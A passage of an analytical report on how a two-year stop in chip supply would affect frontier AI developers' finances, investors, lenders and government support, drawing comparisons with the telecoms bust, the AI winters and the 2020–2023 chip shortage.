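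If every developer paid the higher price for memory, it would delay them all about equally. The delay becomes uneven when some developers have contracts with a price ceiling and others buy on the open market. A developer drops out of the frontier when it can't get the memory at any price or can't raise the money for a deposit.

Falling prices can also give the false impression that the shortage is ending. Contract prices for NAND flash, the memory used in storage drives, may fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, according to a forecast that Korea JoongAng Daily cites. Part of the reason is that Chinese cloud companies can't get GPUs, so they have cut their orders for flash.

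What the developers themselves do is better evidence, although most signs also have a less dramatic explanation:

| Sign | What it may mean | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A developer skips a generation of models while its rivals release theirs | It can't get enough compute to stay at the frontier | It has chosen to delay, as Anthropic did |
| A developer builds its main products on a rival's model | It has stopped competing at the frontier | It needs a stopgap until its next model is ready |
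| A developer sublets chips or resells its memory contracts | It is leaving, and a rival may inherit its capacity | A more efficient model has left it with spare chips |
| A cloud company buys a developer that rents from it | Fewer companies are making independent decisions about speed | The developer wanted secure access to chips and will keep racing |
| A developer closes side products | It is short of compute but wants to stay in the race | The products were losing money |
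| A large buyer cancels orders for one component | It can't get another component that it needs | It already has plenty in stock |

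## Whether investors keep paying through a hardware drought

A developer can outlast a chip shortage only if someone keeps paying its bills. A long shortage, or hardware drought, gives investors a reason to put in more money, because whoever owns working chips can charge more for them. It also gives investors a reason to withdraw, because the growth they paid for depends on chips that haven't arrived.

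### How scarcity attracts money

Anthropic's share-sale filings show that suppliers can charge more for compute when chips are scarce. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers wanted more compute than it had booked, so it bought $5.0 billion worth at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that this cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) imply a total compute bill of nearly $10 billion for the quarter, so these purchases made up about half of it. OpenAI also bought costly capacity at short notice in 2025, and its gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026).

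The extra money goes to whoever owns the chips. The short-term purchases helped turn Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. In a hardware drought, investors in a cloud company with spare chips would do well, while investors in a developer that rents its chips might do badly even if it had customers waiting.

Fear of a hardware shortage also makes buyers commit earlier. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Including leases and later deals, it had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Some suppliers also fund their customers. A supplier with a full order book has the cash to do this and a reason to keep its customers solvent. When Anthropic went public,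 it raised a further $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

A drought can also ease the financial strain on the biggest spenders. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital investment of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, which is the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to minus $45.2 billion from plus $36.4 billion a year before, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Amazon invested $75.8 billion and had a free cash flow of minus $33.5 billion. If a shortage had halved its investment and changed nothing else, its free cash flow would have been about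 plus $4 billion. The big cloud companies could therefore end a drought with more cash to bid for the first new chips than they would otherwise have had.

### How a drought drives money away

Shareholders in AI developers are paying for growth. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI probably couldn't serve that much demand if new chips stopped arriving.

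A delay alone should leave most of a company's value intact. A two-year wait reduces it by 17% at a discount rate of 10%, and by 28% at 17.5%. A change in investors' beliefs during the wait may reduce that value more. Prospective buyers put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, but at $1.2–1.3 trillion after a sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They cut their estimate by 35–40% in about a month, without any hardware drought.

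Lenders are less able to wait, because loans have due dates. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time* (2026) cites an estimate by Wells Fargo analysts that bonds financed around a third of the year's AI capital spending.

Data centres are the most exposed, because their owners spend heavily on land and equipment long before any tenant pays rent. The rating agency S&P downgraded the bonds of one company, Edged Compute, after delays in power transmission pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. A lack of chips could expose lenders to similar delays. If a company borrowed $10 billion for a data centre that then stood empty for two years, it would owe about $1.4 billion in interest by the end at a rate of 7%, and about $3.8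 billion at 17.5%.

### What decides between them

Bond prices in late 2026 already show which borrowers investors would abandon first. A bond's spread is the extra yield that investors demand over a very safe bond. CNA's figures show how much spreads rose over three months:

| Borrower | Rise in spread, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (median) | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers (median) | 0.30 |
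| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon | 0.61 |
| Data-centre projects (median) | 1.18 |
| Oracle (median) | 1.78 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 2.90 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds (median) | 5.57 |

Investors were worried about returns on AI spending even though no hardware drought had begun, and the differences between borrowers suggest what would matter in one. Oracle is large and established, but its debt far exceeds the cash it generates, and its spread rose about twelve times as much as those of the four giants. Current revenue matters too, including the revenue of a data centre's tenant. Black Pearl and Galaxy both own data centres, but lenders had much more trust in the one that rents to Amazon.

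CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was paying the most to borrow. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes a report that in October the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years. Such figures tend to overstate the real chance, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking on the risk. By December its unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5%, yet it expected to pay only 7–7.5% on a loan secured by Nvidia chips. A drought could make existing chips even better collateral, since a lender could resell them for more. But CoreWeave can't pledge chips that Nvidia hasn't delivered, so it would struggle to use this cheaper borrowing to grow.

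The drought's effect depends partly on how long lenders expect it to last. If a replacement factory has an opening date, they can extend a loan until then. In a blockade they would have no such date, and might refuse to extend the loan or charge a rate closer to CoreWeave's. At 17.5%, a debt of $10 billion grows to $16.2 billion in three years if the borrower pays nothing. Uncertainty about when the drought will end can therefore bankrupt a company whose building would have been profitable once the chips arrived.

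### How long a developer could last

Consider a developer with $100 billion in cash and annual revenue of $50 billion. It has fixed compute commitments of $70 billion a year and spends another $20 billion a year on staff and other costs. If it can't raise more money, it will last:

months = 12 × cash ÷ (commitments + other costs − revenue) = 12 × 100 ÷ (70 + 20 − 50) = 30

It would survive the 24-month stop in Taiwanese production used as the reference case above, with $20 billion left. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

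| Change to the example | Months until the cash runs out |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Scarcity lets it raise revenue by 20% | 40 |
| Suppliers don't bill for a quarter of its commitments, because they can't deliver | 53 |
| Revenue falls by 20% | 24 |
| Commitments rise to $100 billion a year after the first 12 months | 22 |
| A $30 billion debt falls due and nobody will refinance it | 21 |

The third row depends on the contract terms. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier is in serious breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The cloud company Nscale, by contrast, bills Anthropic only as it delivers capacity. If all contracts were like Nscale's, a drought would delay the payments along with the chips. A developer is in most danger when it owes money for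 buildings, leases or deposits that it can't use yet.

An AI company could also earn more from its existing chips by using fewer of them for research and more to serve paying customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and earned $16.29 billion in revenue. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that compute, or 27%. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, with free access to Claude accounting for the rest. Each dollar of compute used for paying customers therefore brought in about $6.80. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its research compute to paying customers and earned the same return on it, its revenue would have been 25% higher.

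With 25% more revenue, the developer in the example would survive for about 44 months instead of 30. The return from selling more compute would probably fall as the developer served less eager customers, but Anthropic reports that demand exceeds its supply. Selling compute would also slow the developer's research. In Gan's race model, each extra point of research saves more time when compute is frozen, so a developer with little cash would be selling its research capacity just when it was most useful in the race, while one with plenty of cash could keep more of its chips on research.

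Anthropic has roughly $237 billion in cash. It held $132 billion at the end of September and received about $79.4 billion from its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The private sale added $26 billion. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. With no revenue and no other costs, it could pay bills that size for more than three years. Later years would be harder to cover. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity.

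OpenAI has less financial room to withstand a drought. It had just over $100 billion in cash at the end of September and expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026). At that rate its cash would last 30 months, but the forecast assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion, which implies spending of about $145 billion. OpenAI expects revenue of about $13 billion in the last quarter of 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026). If a drought held revenue at that level, $52 billion a year, and spending went ahead as planned, the cash would last 13 months.

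To last 24 months, OpenAI would have to spend about 30% less than planned. Part of that cut might happen automatically, since OpenAI wouldn't pay for some of the chips it didn't receive. New investors could also help, but OpenAI has already reduced the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic could wait much longer for supply to return, so a drought could leave the two companies unequal even if it set their compute back equally.

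Lower research spending might also please some shareholders. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) argues that slower development could improve Anthropic's efficiency and let it focus on earning money from existing models. That works best if rivals slow down too. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic presents AI that helps build better AI as the core of its plan, and warns in the filing that its business will lose to rivals without it. A general drought reduces that risk because rivals are also short of chips.

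### The telecoms bust

The telecoms bust that began in 2000 is a closer comparison than AI research's own funding collapses, because telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to build. In the late 1990s, American carriers laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. The industry often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July.

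Investment fell steeply, and much of the fibre lay unused for years. New owners later bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost, and traffic from online video and cloud computing eventually filled many of the cables. Shareholders lost their money, but the surviving capacity made the next round of internet companies cheaper to build.

The comparison suggests that failed AI companies might leave useful assets behind. Land, buildings and power connections can last for decades, so a richer rival could buy them cheaply and restart quickly. Chips age worse than cables, which can carry more traffic even after ten years if they get better equipment at each end. A chip from before a drought will be slower than the new ones that arrive afterwards and use more power for the same work.

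The causes are also nearly opposite, since carriers had too much capacity and too few customers, while in a drought customers compete for scarce chips. The danger of a telecoms-style bust may therefore be greatest when the drought ends. Buyers who fear a shortage order early and sometimes order more than they need. If all those orders arrive at once, the price of compute could collapse while buyers still owe fixed payments at the old price. Wells Fargo's analysts think AI companies now fund a larger share of their investment through the bond market than telecoms companies did, which would make such a collapse more dangerous for lenders.

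### Whether governments would take over

Governments already fund some AI compute, but on a much smaller scale. In 2024, India approved a programme worth roughly $1.25 billion that includes cheap access to chips for researchers and start-ups. China set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, in January 2025, and the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres the next month. In August 2025, the United States agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company. These four commitments add up to about $39 billion, much of it spread over several years, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent that much in about 17 days of the third quarter of 2026.

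Public research machines are smaller still. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the most powerful in Europe when it opened in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, or around 0.03% of the world's stock by Stanford HAI's count.

Governments would need roughly $240 billion a year, or 27 times the price of the Intel stake, to replace just the third of investment that comes from bonds. Large countries could borrow that much in a war or a similar emergency, but otherwise the borrowing would be hard to explain to voters.

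Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, have more money available and have already paid for part of the race, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) notes. Abu Dhabi's MGX, for example, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. These funds want a return, so they may lose confidence along with private investors. But some also want data centres and expertise at home, which could persuade them to keep investing after others stop.

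Big suppliers would probably rescue a developer before any government did. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The $26 billion Anthropic raised from suppliers and other technology companies was almost three times the price of the Intel stake. A supplier that rescues a developer keeps a customer and may gain some influence over a rival.

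A government that took over from private investors would change what the developers are racing for. It would care more about keeping the technology at home than about profit, so it might keep paying for years after private investors had given up. A developer that would otherwise have run out of money would stay in the race. The government might also insist on domestic chips even when foreign ones were better.

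State money could raise or lower safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6 chose a safety level of 0.5. A government that owned part of every domestic developer would care less which of them won. If that lowered enmity to 0.4, safety would rise to 0.75. If the main rival were a foreign state and enmity rose to 1, safety would fall to 0.3. State money is therefore most likely to calm a race within one country and to worsen a race between two.

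Foreign purchases of distressed companies can become political, as one did on a small scale after the telecoms bust. In 2003, a company owned by Singapore's state investor bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million. Its Hong Kong partner had withdrawn from the deal after American officials raised security concerns. If a drought left American AI companies for sale, officials would probably examine foreign state buyers at least as closely.

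### Delayed spending and lost belief

Spending can fall because suppliers are late or because investors no longer want to pay, and it's easy to confuse the two. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than the $50 billion it had expected. Microsoft said that some outside cloud companies had delivered capacity late and that its overall plans hadn't changed. Revenue from its Azure cloud business grew 48%. Even so, shares in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius each fell about 5% after the announcement.

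The missing $4.8 billion was not due to Microsoft losing faith in AI, but the fall in the cloud companies' shares may still have been reasonable. Some of these companies were late, and a company that is paid on delivery has to keep paying interest while it waits for its money. It can go bankrupt over a delay that matters little to the buyer.

Share prices are also hard to interpret. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their third-quarter results. At the time, Google had more demand for its data centres than it could meet. Investors disliked the cost of the build-out, but they were also reacting to slower growth in Google's search business. Borrowing might also fall without a drought. UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects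 AI-related debt issuance to reach $685 billion in 2027 and then drop by 23% in 2028. Anyone measuring how a shortage in 2028 affected borrowing would have to compare borrowing with that lower forecast.

Conversely, a full order book doesn't prove that investors still believe, because a company may be unable to cancel its orders or may hold an option it never intends to use. Anthropic's deal for chips from SpaceX's AI business is worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice.

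The price of short-term compute helps show whether spending has fallen because chips are late or because customers want less compute. If buyers still pay a large premium for chips they can use immediately, late deliveries are the likelier cause, and spending may recover when the chips arrive. If the premium falls along with spending before new supply arrives, demand has probably weakened. Lenders can still cut off a weak developer while the premium is high, so its borrowing costs are worth tracking too.

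## What the AI winters did to expectations and research culture

AI research has slowed for years at a time before. Histories of the field usually describe two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell sharply, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in 1987. In both, sponsors and customers lost confidence in what AI could do, so the winters are an imperfect guide to a slowdown that starts with a chip shortage. They are still useful evidence of what a long slowdown can change.

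### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

In the early 1970s, Britain's two main centres of AI research, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive computers from the United States. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the work, was already worried that British AI wasn't delivering what researchers had promised. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for a review.

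Lighthill took about two months to complete his survey, which the council published in 1973 with replies from other scientists as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He found respectable but disappointing progress in advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text, and in computer models of the brain. He called the work meant to connect these areas "Building Robots", and it had done so much worse that he doubted AI was a coherent field.

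Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search. If a program has 10 options at each step, it must check a million sequences to search six steps ahead and a billion to search nine. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving, this growth quickly cancelled out the advantage of more powerful machines, which gave anyone who accepted his argument little reason to buy Edinburgh a better computer.

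The council had motives besides disappointing results. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that it had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), writes that the council wanted grounds to withdraw funding from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, adds that the council had learned of quarrels among the senior scientists there. Howe later ran the department, so he knew the quarrels at first hand but was not neutral.

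Bushell says that money for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up, but neither he nor Howe says how much was cut. One sign of the effect is that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979, according to Williams (2024). Howe says the loss of confidence lasted a decade.

In the United States, most of the money came from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had funded a few well-connected laboratories without formal competitive review. In 1973, Congress barred it from paying for research that wasn't directly related to military needs, and the agency became DARPA. Haigh traces the law to worries during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over universities. Those worries had little to do with whether AI worked. Holloway's *The First AI Winter* reports that DARPA also cancelled $3 million a year for speech research at Carnegie Mellon University.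 That figure comes from a popular history rather than a budget record and covers only one laboratory, so it can't be used as a national total.

### Whether the first winter was general

Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. When the Lighthill report came out in 1973, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, in what people usually describe as the depths of the winter, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. References to artificial intelligence in English-language books also rose through the decade.

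Membership and book references measure interest rather than funding, so they don't disprove that funding was cut. Haigh suggests that the cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, and that people from those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Researchers at other universities had never had large military contracts to lose. He also doubts that Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory set off a collapse abroad.

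A shortage of chips could divide the field in a similar way. If it stopped the largest training runs, the leading companies might remember it as a disaster while the number of people working on AI kept growing.

### The bust after 1987

Haigh does accept the second winter, which followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best-known one, XCON, turned orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into detailed configurations. It began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, which Haigh also wrote, for Communications of the ACM, cites an entrepreneur who remembered new expert-system companies appearing about once a week. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone.

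Customers then discovered that these programs, which were meant to replace experts, needed experts to maintain them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, a team few other companies could afford. The programs also couldn't learn, and they became unreliable when a case fell slightly outside their rules.

The hardware market collapsed for a different reason. Symbolics, Lisp Machines and Texas Instruments sold workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had a much larger customer base and overtook the specialised machines at a far lower price. Users had plenty of computing power and stopped paying extra for machines built for AI.

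DARPA had promised Congress that its Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, would have direct military uses. Haigh explains that the initiative rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition made good progress, but other projects disappointed, and at the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its main demonstration, a self-driving land vehicle. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. Haigh quotes the programme's historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". Computing research moved towards fast numerical calculation instead.

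This slump was longer and broader than the first. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. But even this winter may have been mainly American and British, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

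### What researchers promised afterwards

Leading researchers made ambitious predictions before the first AI winter. In 1960, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of taking over every human function in an organisation. Scientists who wrote to Lighthill in 1972 still thought an all-purpose machine intelligence might be possible in the 1980s.

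The next set of promises was narrower but still ambitious. Each expert system covered one speciality, and promoters often presented the idea as a less controversial alternative to AI. Yet Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led the movement, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. Any caution the field had learned from the cuts of 1973 had worn off by 1984, when the Yale researcher Drew McDermott warned a large AI conference that excessive expectations would end in disaster.

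Most of the evidence of restraint after the second winter consists of recommendations for it. Senator calls making careful claims the most obvious lesson of the expert-systems bust, and in 2026 he was still urging AI researchers to do so.

A better-documented change is that expectations shrank to fit what the technology could do. Expert systems survived because Oracle and other database companies built rule-based processing into their products, where it became an ordinary feature.

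### What they called their work

A popular story about the winters is that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" to get funding. Senator says that proposals used terms such as "machine intelligence" and "decision support" instead, but he cites no proposals. In 1984, McDermott described a worst case that ended with everybody hurriedly renaming their projects, but he was imagining what might happen, so his remark isn't evidence that it did.

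Some name changes are documented, though the motives are less clear. In his reply to Lighthill, Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh proposed the term "cognitive science". He had always thought that the point of AI research was to understand the mind, and he largely agreed with Lighthill, so he wasn't using the new name to disguise his work. In the same volume, the computer scientist Roger Needham called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" because it covered too many unrelated activities.

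In Britain, people began to call applied work "knowledge-based systems". Howe says the name described projects that combined AI with methods from computer science and engineering, and he connects it with growing commercial interest in the late 1970s. But when his own university reorganised its AI research in 1974, the year after Lighthill's report, it named the new unit the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

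Senator's counts of paper titles give firmer evidence about the term "expert system". At an annual conference on deployed AI applications, 21 of 73 papers (29%) had "expert" in the title between 1989 and 1991, compared with 10 of 51 (20%) between 1994 and 1996. Researchers dropped the fashionable term faster than people who were still using the technology. Over the same years, it disappeared from paper titles at the main American research conference.

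Neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's AI models, also went by other names for years. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* (2024) notes that until recently people would have grouped them with machine learning or big data rather than AI. The reason was partly intellectual, since mainstream researchers had defined AI around hand-written symbols and rules. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. Researchers who kept working on such networks were therefore outside AI as it was then defined, regardless of what funders thought of the name.

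### Benchmarks and statistics

The winters may have made AI research more rigorous by pushing researchers from impressive demonstrations to statistics and benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing systems by score. Demonstrations had misled people. The most famous was SHRDLU, a program from 1971 that discussed a table of toy blocks in good English. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and the program never worked reliably even with the blocks. A benchmark with unseen questions would have exposed the problem.

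The histories document that funders wanted more specific aims. After 1973, DARPA attached more conditions to its money and required a more direct military purpose. Longuet-Higgins wanted to ask of every technological project exactly what it was meant to achieve, what resources it needed and how likely it was to succeed. Senator says that after the second bust, funders tended to favour particular applications, such as image understanding, over general approaches to AI. A project with a specific aim is easier to score, so these demands could have encouraged benchmarks.

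The difficulty of writing rules by hand could also explain the move to statistics. The work was slow and expensive, so researchers looked for ways to learn rules from data. In 1987, when the bust had barely begun, the main American AI conference was already grouping papers on machine learning with papers on knowledge acquisition. The change was also gradual. When Haigh studied AI at Manchester in the early 1990s, his courses still consisted mostly of symbolic methods and expert systems. It is plausible that the winters caused the shift, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they changed vocabulary and funding.

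### How the competition came back

Researchers tried to use international rivalry to protect their funding during the first winter. In his 1973 reply to Lighthill, Michie said that Britain needed American computers to do significant work against international competition. He also pointed out that the United States supported AI on at least twenty times the British scale, but the council wasn't persuaded.

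Ten years later, a similar argument worked. In 1982, Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build a new kind of computer that would, among other things, understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as a major economic threat to the United States, which had already lost ground to Japan in televisions and motorcycles. In 1983, DARPA launched Strategic Computing. A government-sponsored consortium of American companies backed AI research to counter Japan. Britain started the Alvey Programme in the same year, with joint projects between companies and universities, and European countries set up their own research programme, ESPRIT.

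Britain had unintentionally helped its new rival. Howe says Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that David Warren developed in the depleted department during the 1970s, strongly influenced the Japanese project. When the Alvey programme restored funding, the department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15.

The change had other causes besides fear of Japan. Howe thinks successful expert systems had already eroded the effect of Lighthill's report. In October 1982, Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reassessed British AI research and recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, as Agar's notes record. Nine years earlier, Needham had wanted to forget the label "AI". In the United States, defence officials had never lost interest to the same degree. In 1981, before Japan's project began, an advisory board to the Pentagon ranked AI second among the technologies most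 likely to transform defence in the 1990s.

A foreign rival therefore seems to have mattered once governments again had some reason to think that AI would work. In 1973, Michie could point to a rival but had little evidence that convinced the council, while campaigners in 1983 had a rival and more convincing evidence. A decade of reduced funding had not lowered what countries expected to gain from a lead in computing, so governments began racing again when their confidence returned. The United States had funded early AI because of its Cold War rivalry with the Soviet Union, but by the 1980s the feared opponent was Japan, an ally with better factories.

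The field took longer to recover from the second winter, and results contributed more to that recovery than a foreign programme did. Neural networks brought AI back to prominence in the 2010s, after decades in which most of the field had ignored them.

### Lost belief and lost supply

The AI winters differ most from a chip shock in how they began. Sponsors in the winters chose not to buy more computers even though they could have, whereas in the reference case, a 24-month stop in chip supply from Taiwan, they would be unable to buy the computers they wanted.

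| | Lost belief | Lost supply |
|---|---|---|
| Why work slows | Sponsors no longer expect results worth the money | Sponsors expect results but can't get enough hardware |
| Specialised hardware | Loses customers, as Lisp machines did | Becomes more valuable |
| A missed milestone | People blame the methods | People blame the shortage |
| Recovery | Needs new results, and perhaps a new rival | Can begin when deliveries do |

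A shortage can even strengthen belief, because nobody can test a developer's claim that its next model would have been a breakthrough with enough chips. Something like this happened in the early 1980s. According to War on the Rocks, computing power was the key limit on AI at the time, and this encouraged calls for more research. Lighthill had looked at similarly limited machines and concluded that better ones wouldn't help much. A lack of hardware can therefore be used to argue for either more spending or less, depending on what people think the hardware would achieve.

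The winters also lasted much longer than the reference case, a chip stop of twenty-four months. British confidence took about ten years to recover, and the vocabulary of expert systems faded over several conferences. Many researchers need more than two years to change direction, so the chip stop would probably leave research culture much as it was unless something else went wrong.

### How a hardware drought could become a winter

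One danger is that customers find, during the two-year wait, that the AI they already have doesn't save them money. Expert systems failed to save many companies money because they cost too much to maintain and the problem they solved was often a small part of the job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's day. If many customers cancelled their AI subscriptions even though nothing better was coming, the shortage would no longer explain the weak demand.

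High hardware prices could also make sponsors ask harder questions, as the cost of American computers did in Britain. Haigh says early AI was so vulnerable to a few sceptical officials because it was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, needed expensive computers, and had no products that could attract other sponsors. Frontier AI is still concentrated in a few developers and still needs expensive computers. But these developers have paying customers, so one critical report would probably do much less damage than Lighthill's did.

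People might also decide that more chips wouldn't help. Since the shortage prevents them from testing this directly, they would need other evidence. A developer with a large stock of chips might use many more of them and get little improvement, while its rivals stand still. Or researchers might find ways to do on old chips what everybody had expected to need new ones for. The second discovery would hurt chipmakers, much as cheap workstations hurt the makers of Lisp machines, but it wouldn't discredit AI. Developers would have more reason to race, since progress would no longer depend on chip deliveries.

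Confidence in AI may be most at risk after a chip shortage ends. Strategic Computing assumed that existing methods would work once the hardware improved, but most of its projects disappointed anyway. A developer that had spent two years telling investors that only a chip shortage was holding it back would face a similar test. It could no longer blame the shortage if the first large models trained on the new chips were only slightly better than the old ones.

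## How governments respond to shortage, from the 2020s chip crisis to the CHIPS Act

When chips run short, a government can help buyers through the shortage or conclude that depending on foreign suppliers is dangerous in itself. The second reaction leads to technology nationalism, policy that treats domestic control of a technology as a matter of national power. If supply shocks reliably produce technology nationalism, states would race harder after an AI slowdown than before it. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 is a good test because the United States Congress was working on chip legislation before, during and after the worst of it.

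### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders. People working from home were buying laptops and game consoles, so chipmakers gave the spare capacity to electronics companies. Car sales recovered quickly, and by December carmakers were reporting chip shortages. In early 2021, a winter storm stopped factories in Texas and a fire stopped one in Japan. Lockdowns in Malaysia worsened the shortage that summer. Rivalry between the United States and China also contributed, since Huawei had stockpiled chips in 2020 before American restrictions cut it off.

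In late January 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would cost the car industry $60.6 billion in revenue that year (International Business Times, 2021). By September, it had raised its estimate to $210 billion and 7.7 million vehicles (*Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion*, 2021). That is about $27,000 per vehicle, so the figure counts lost sales at full price and overstates the damage to profits. Carmakers also charged more for the cars they did build.

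Makers of medical devices and household appliances also ran short of chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need for Congress to Pass U.S. Innovation* describes a survey with more than 150 responses, which found that the typical buyer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. Most chip factories were already running at 90% of capacity or more. The worst bottlenecks were in chips that mostly had nothing to do with frontier AI: older processors, analog chips (which manage power, among other things), and chips for sensors and switches.

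### Which came first

The order of events decides much of the causal question:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 and 2019 | China launches the first two rounds of its state chip fund |
| May 2020 | Washington restricts sales of foreign-made chips to Huawei |
| 10 June 2020 | Senators introduce the CHIPS for America bill |
| July 2020 | The Senate adopts a version of it by 96 votes to 4 |
| December 2020 | Carmakers begin to report that they are short of chips |
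| 1 January 2021 | The chip programme becomes law, but without any money |
| 9 August 2022 | President Biden signs the CHIPS Act, with $39 billion for factories |
| 7 October 2022 | Washington restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China |

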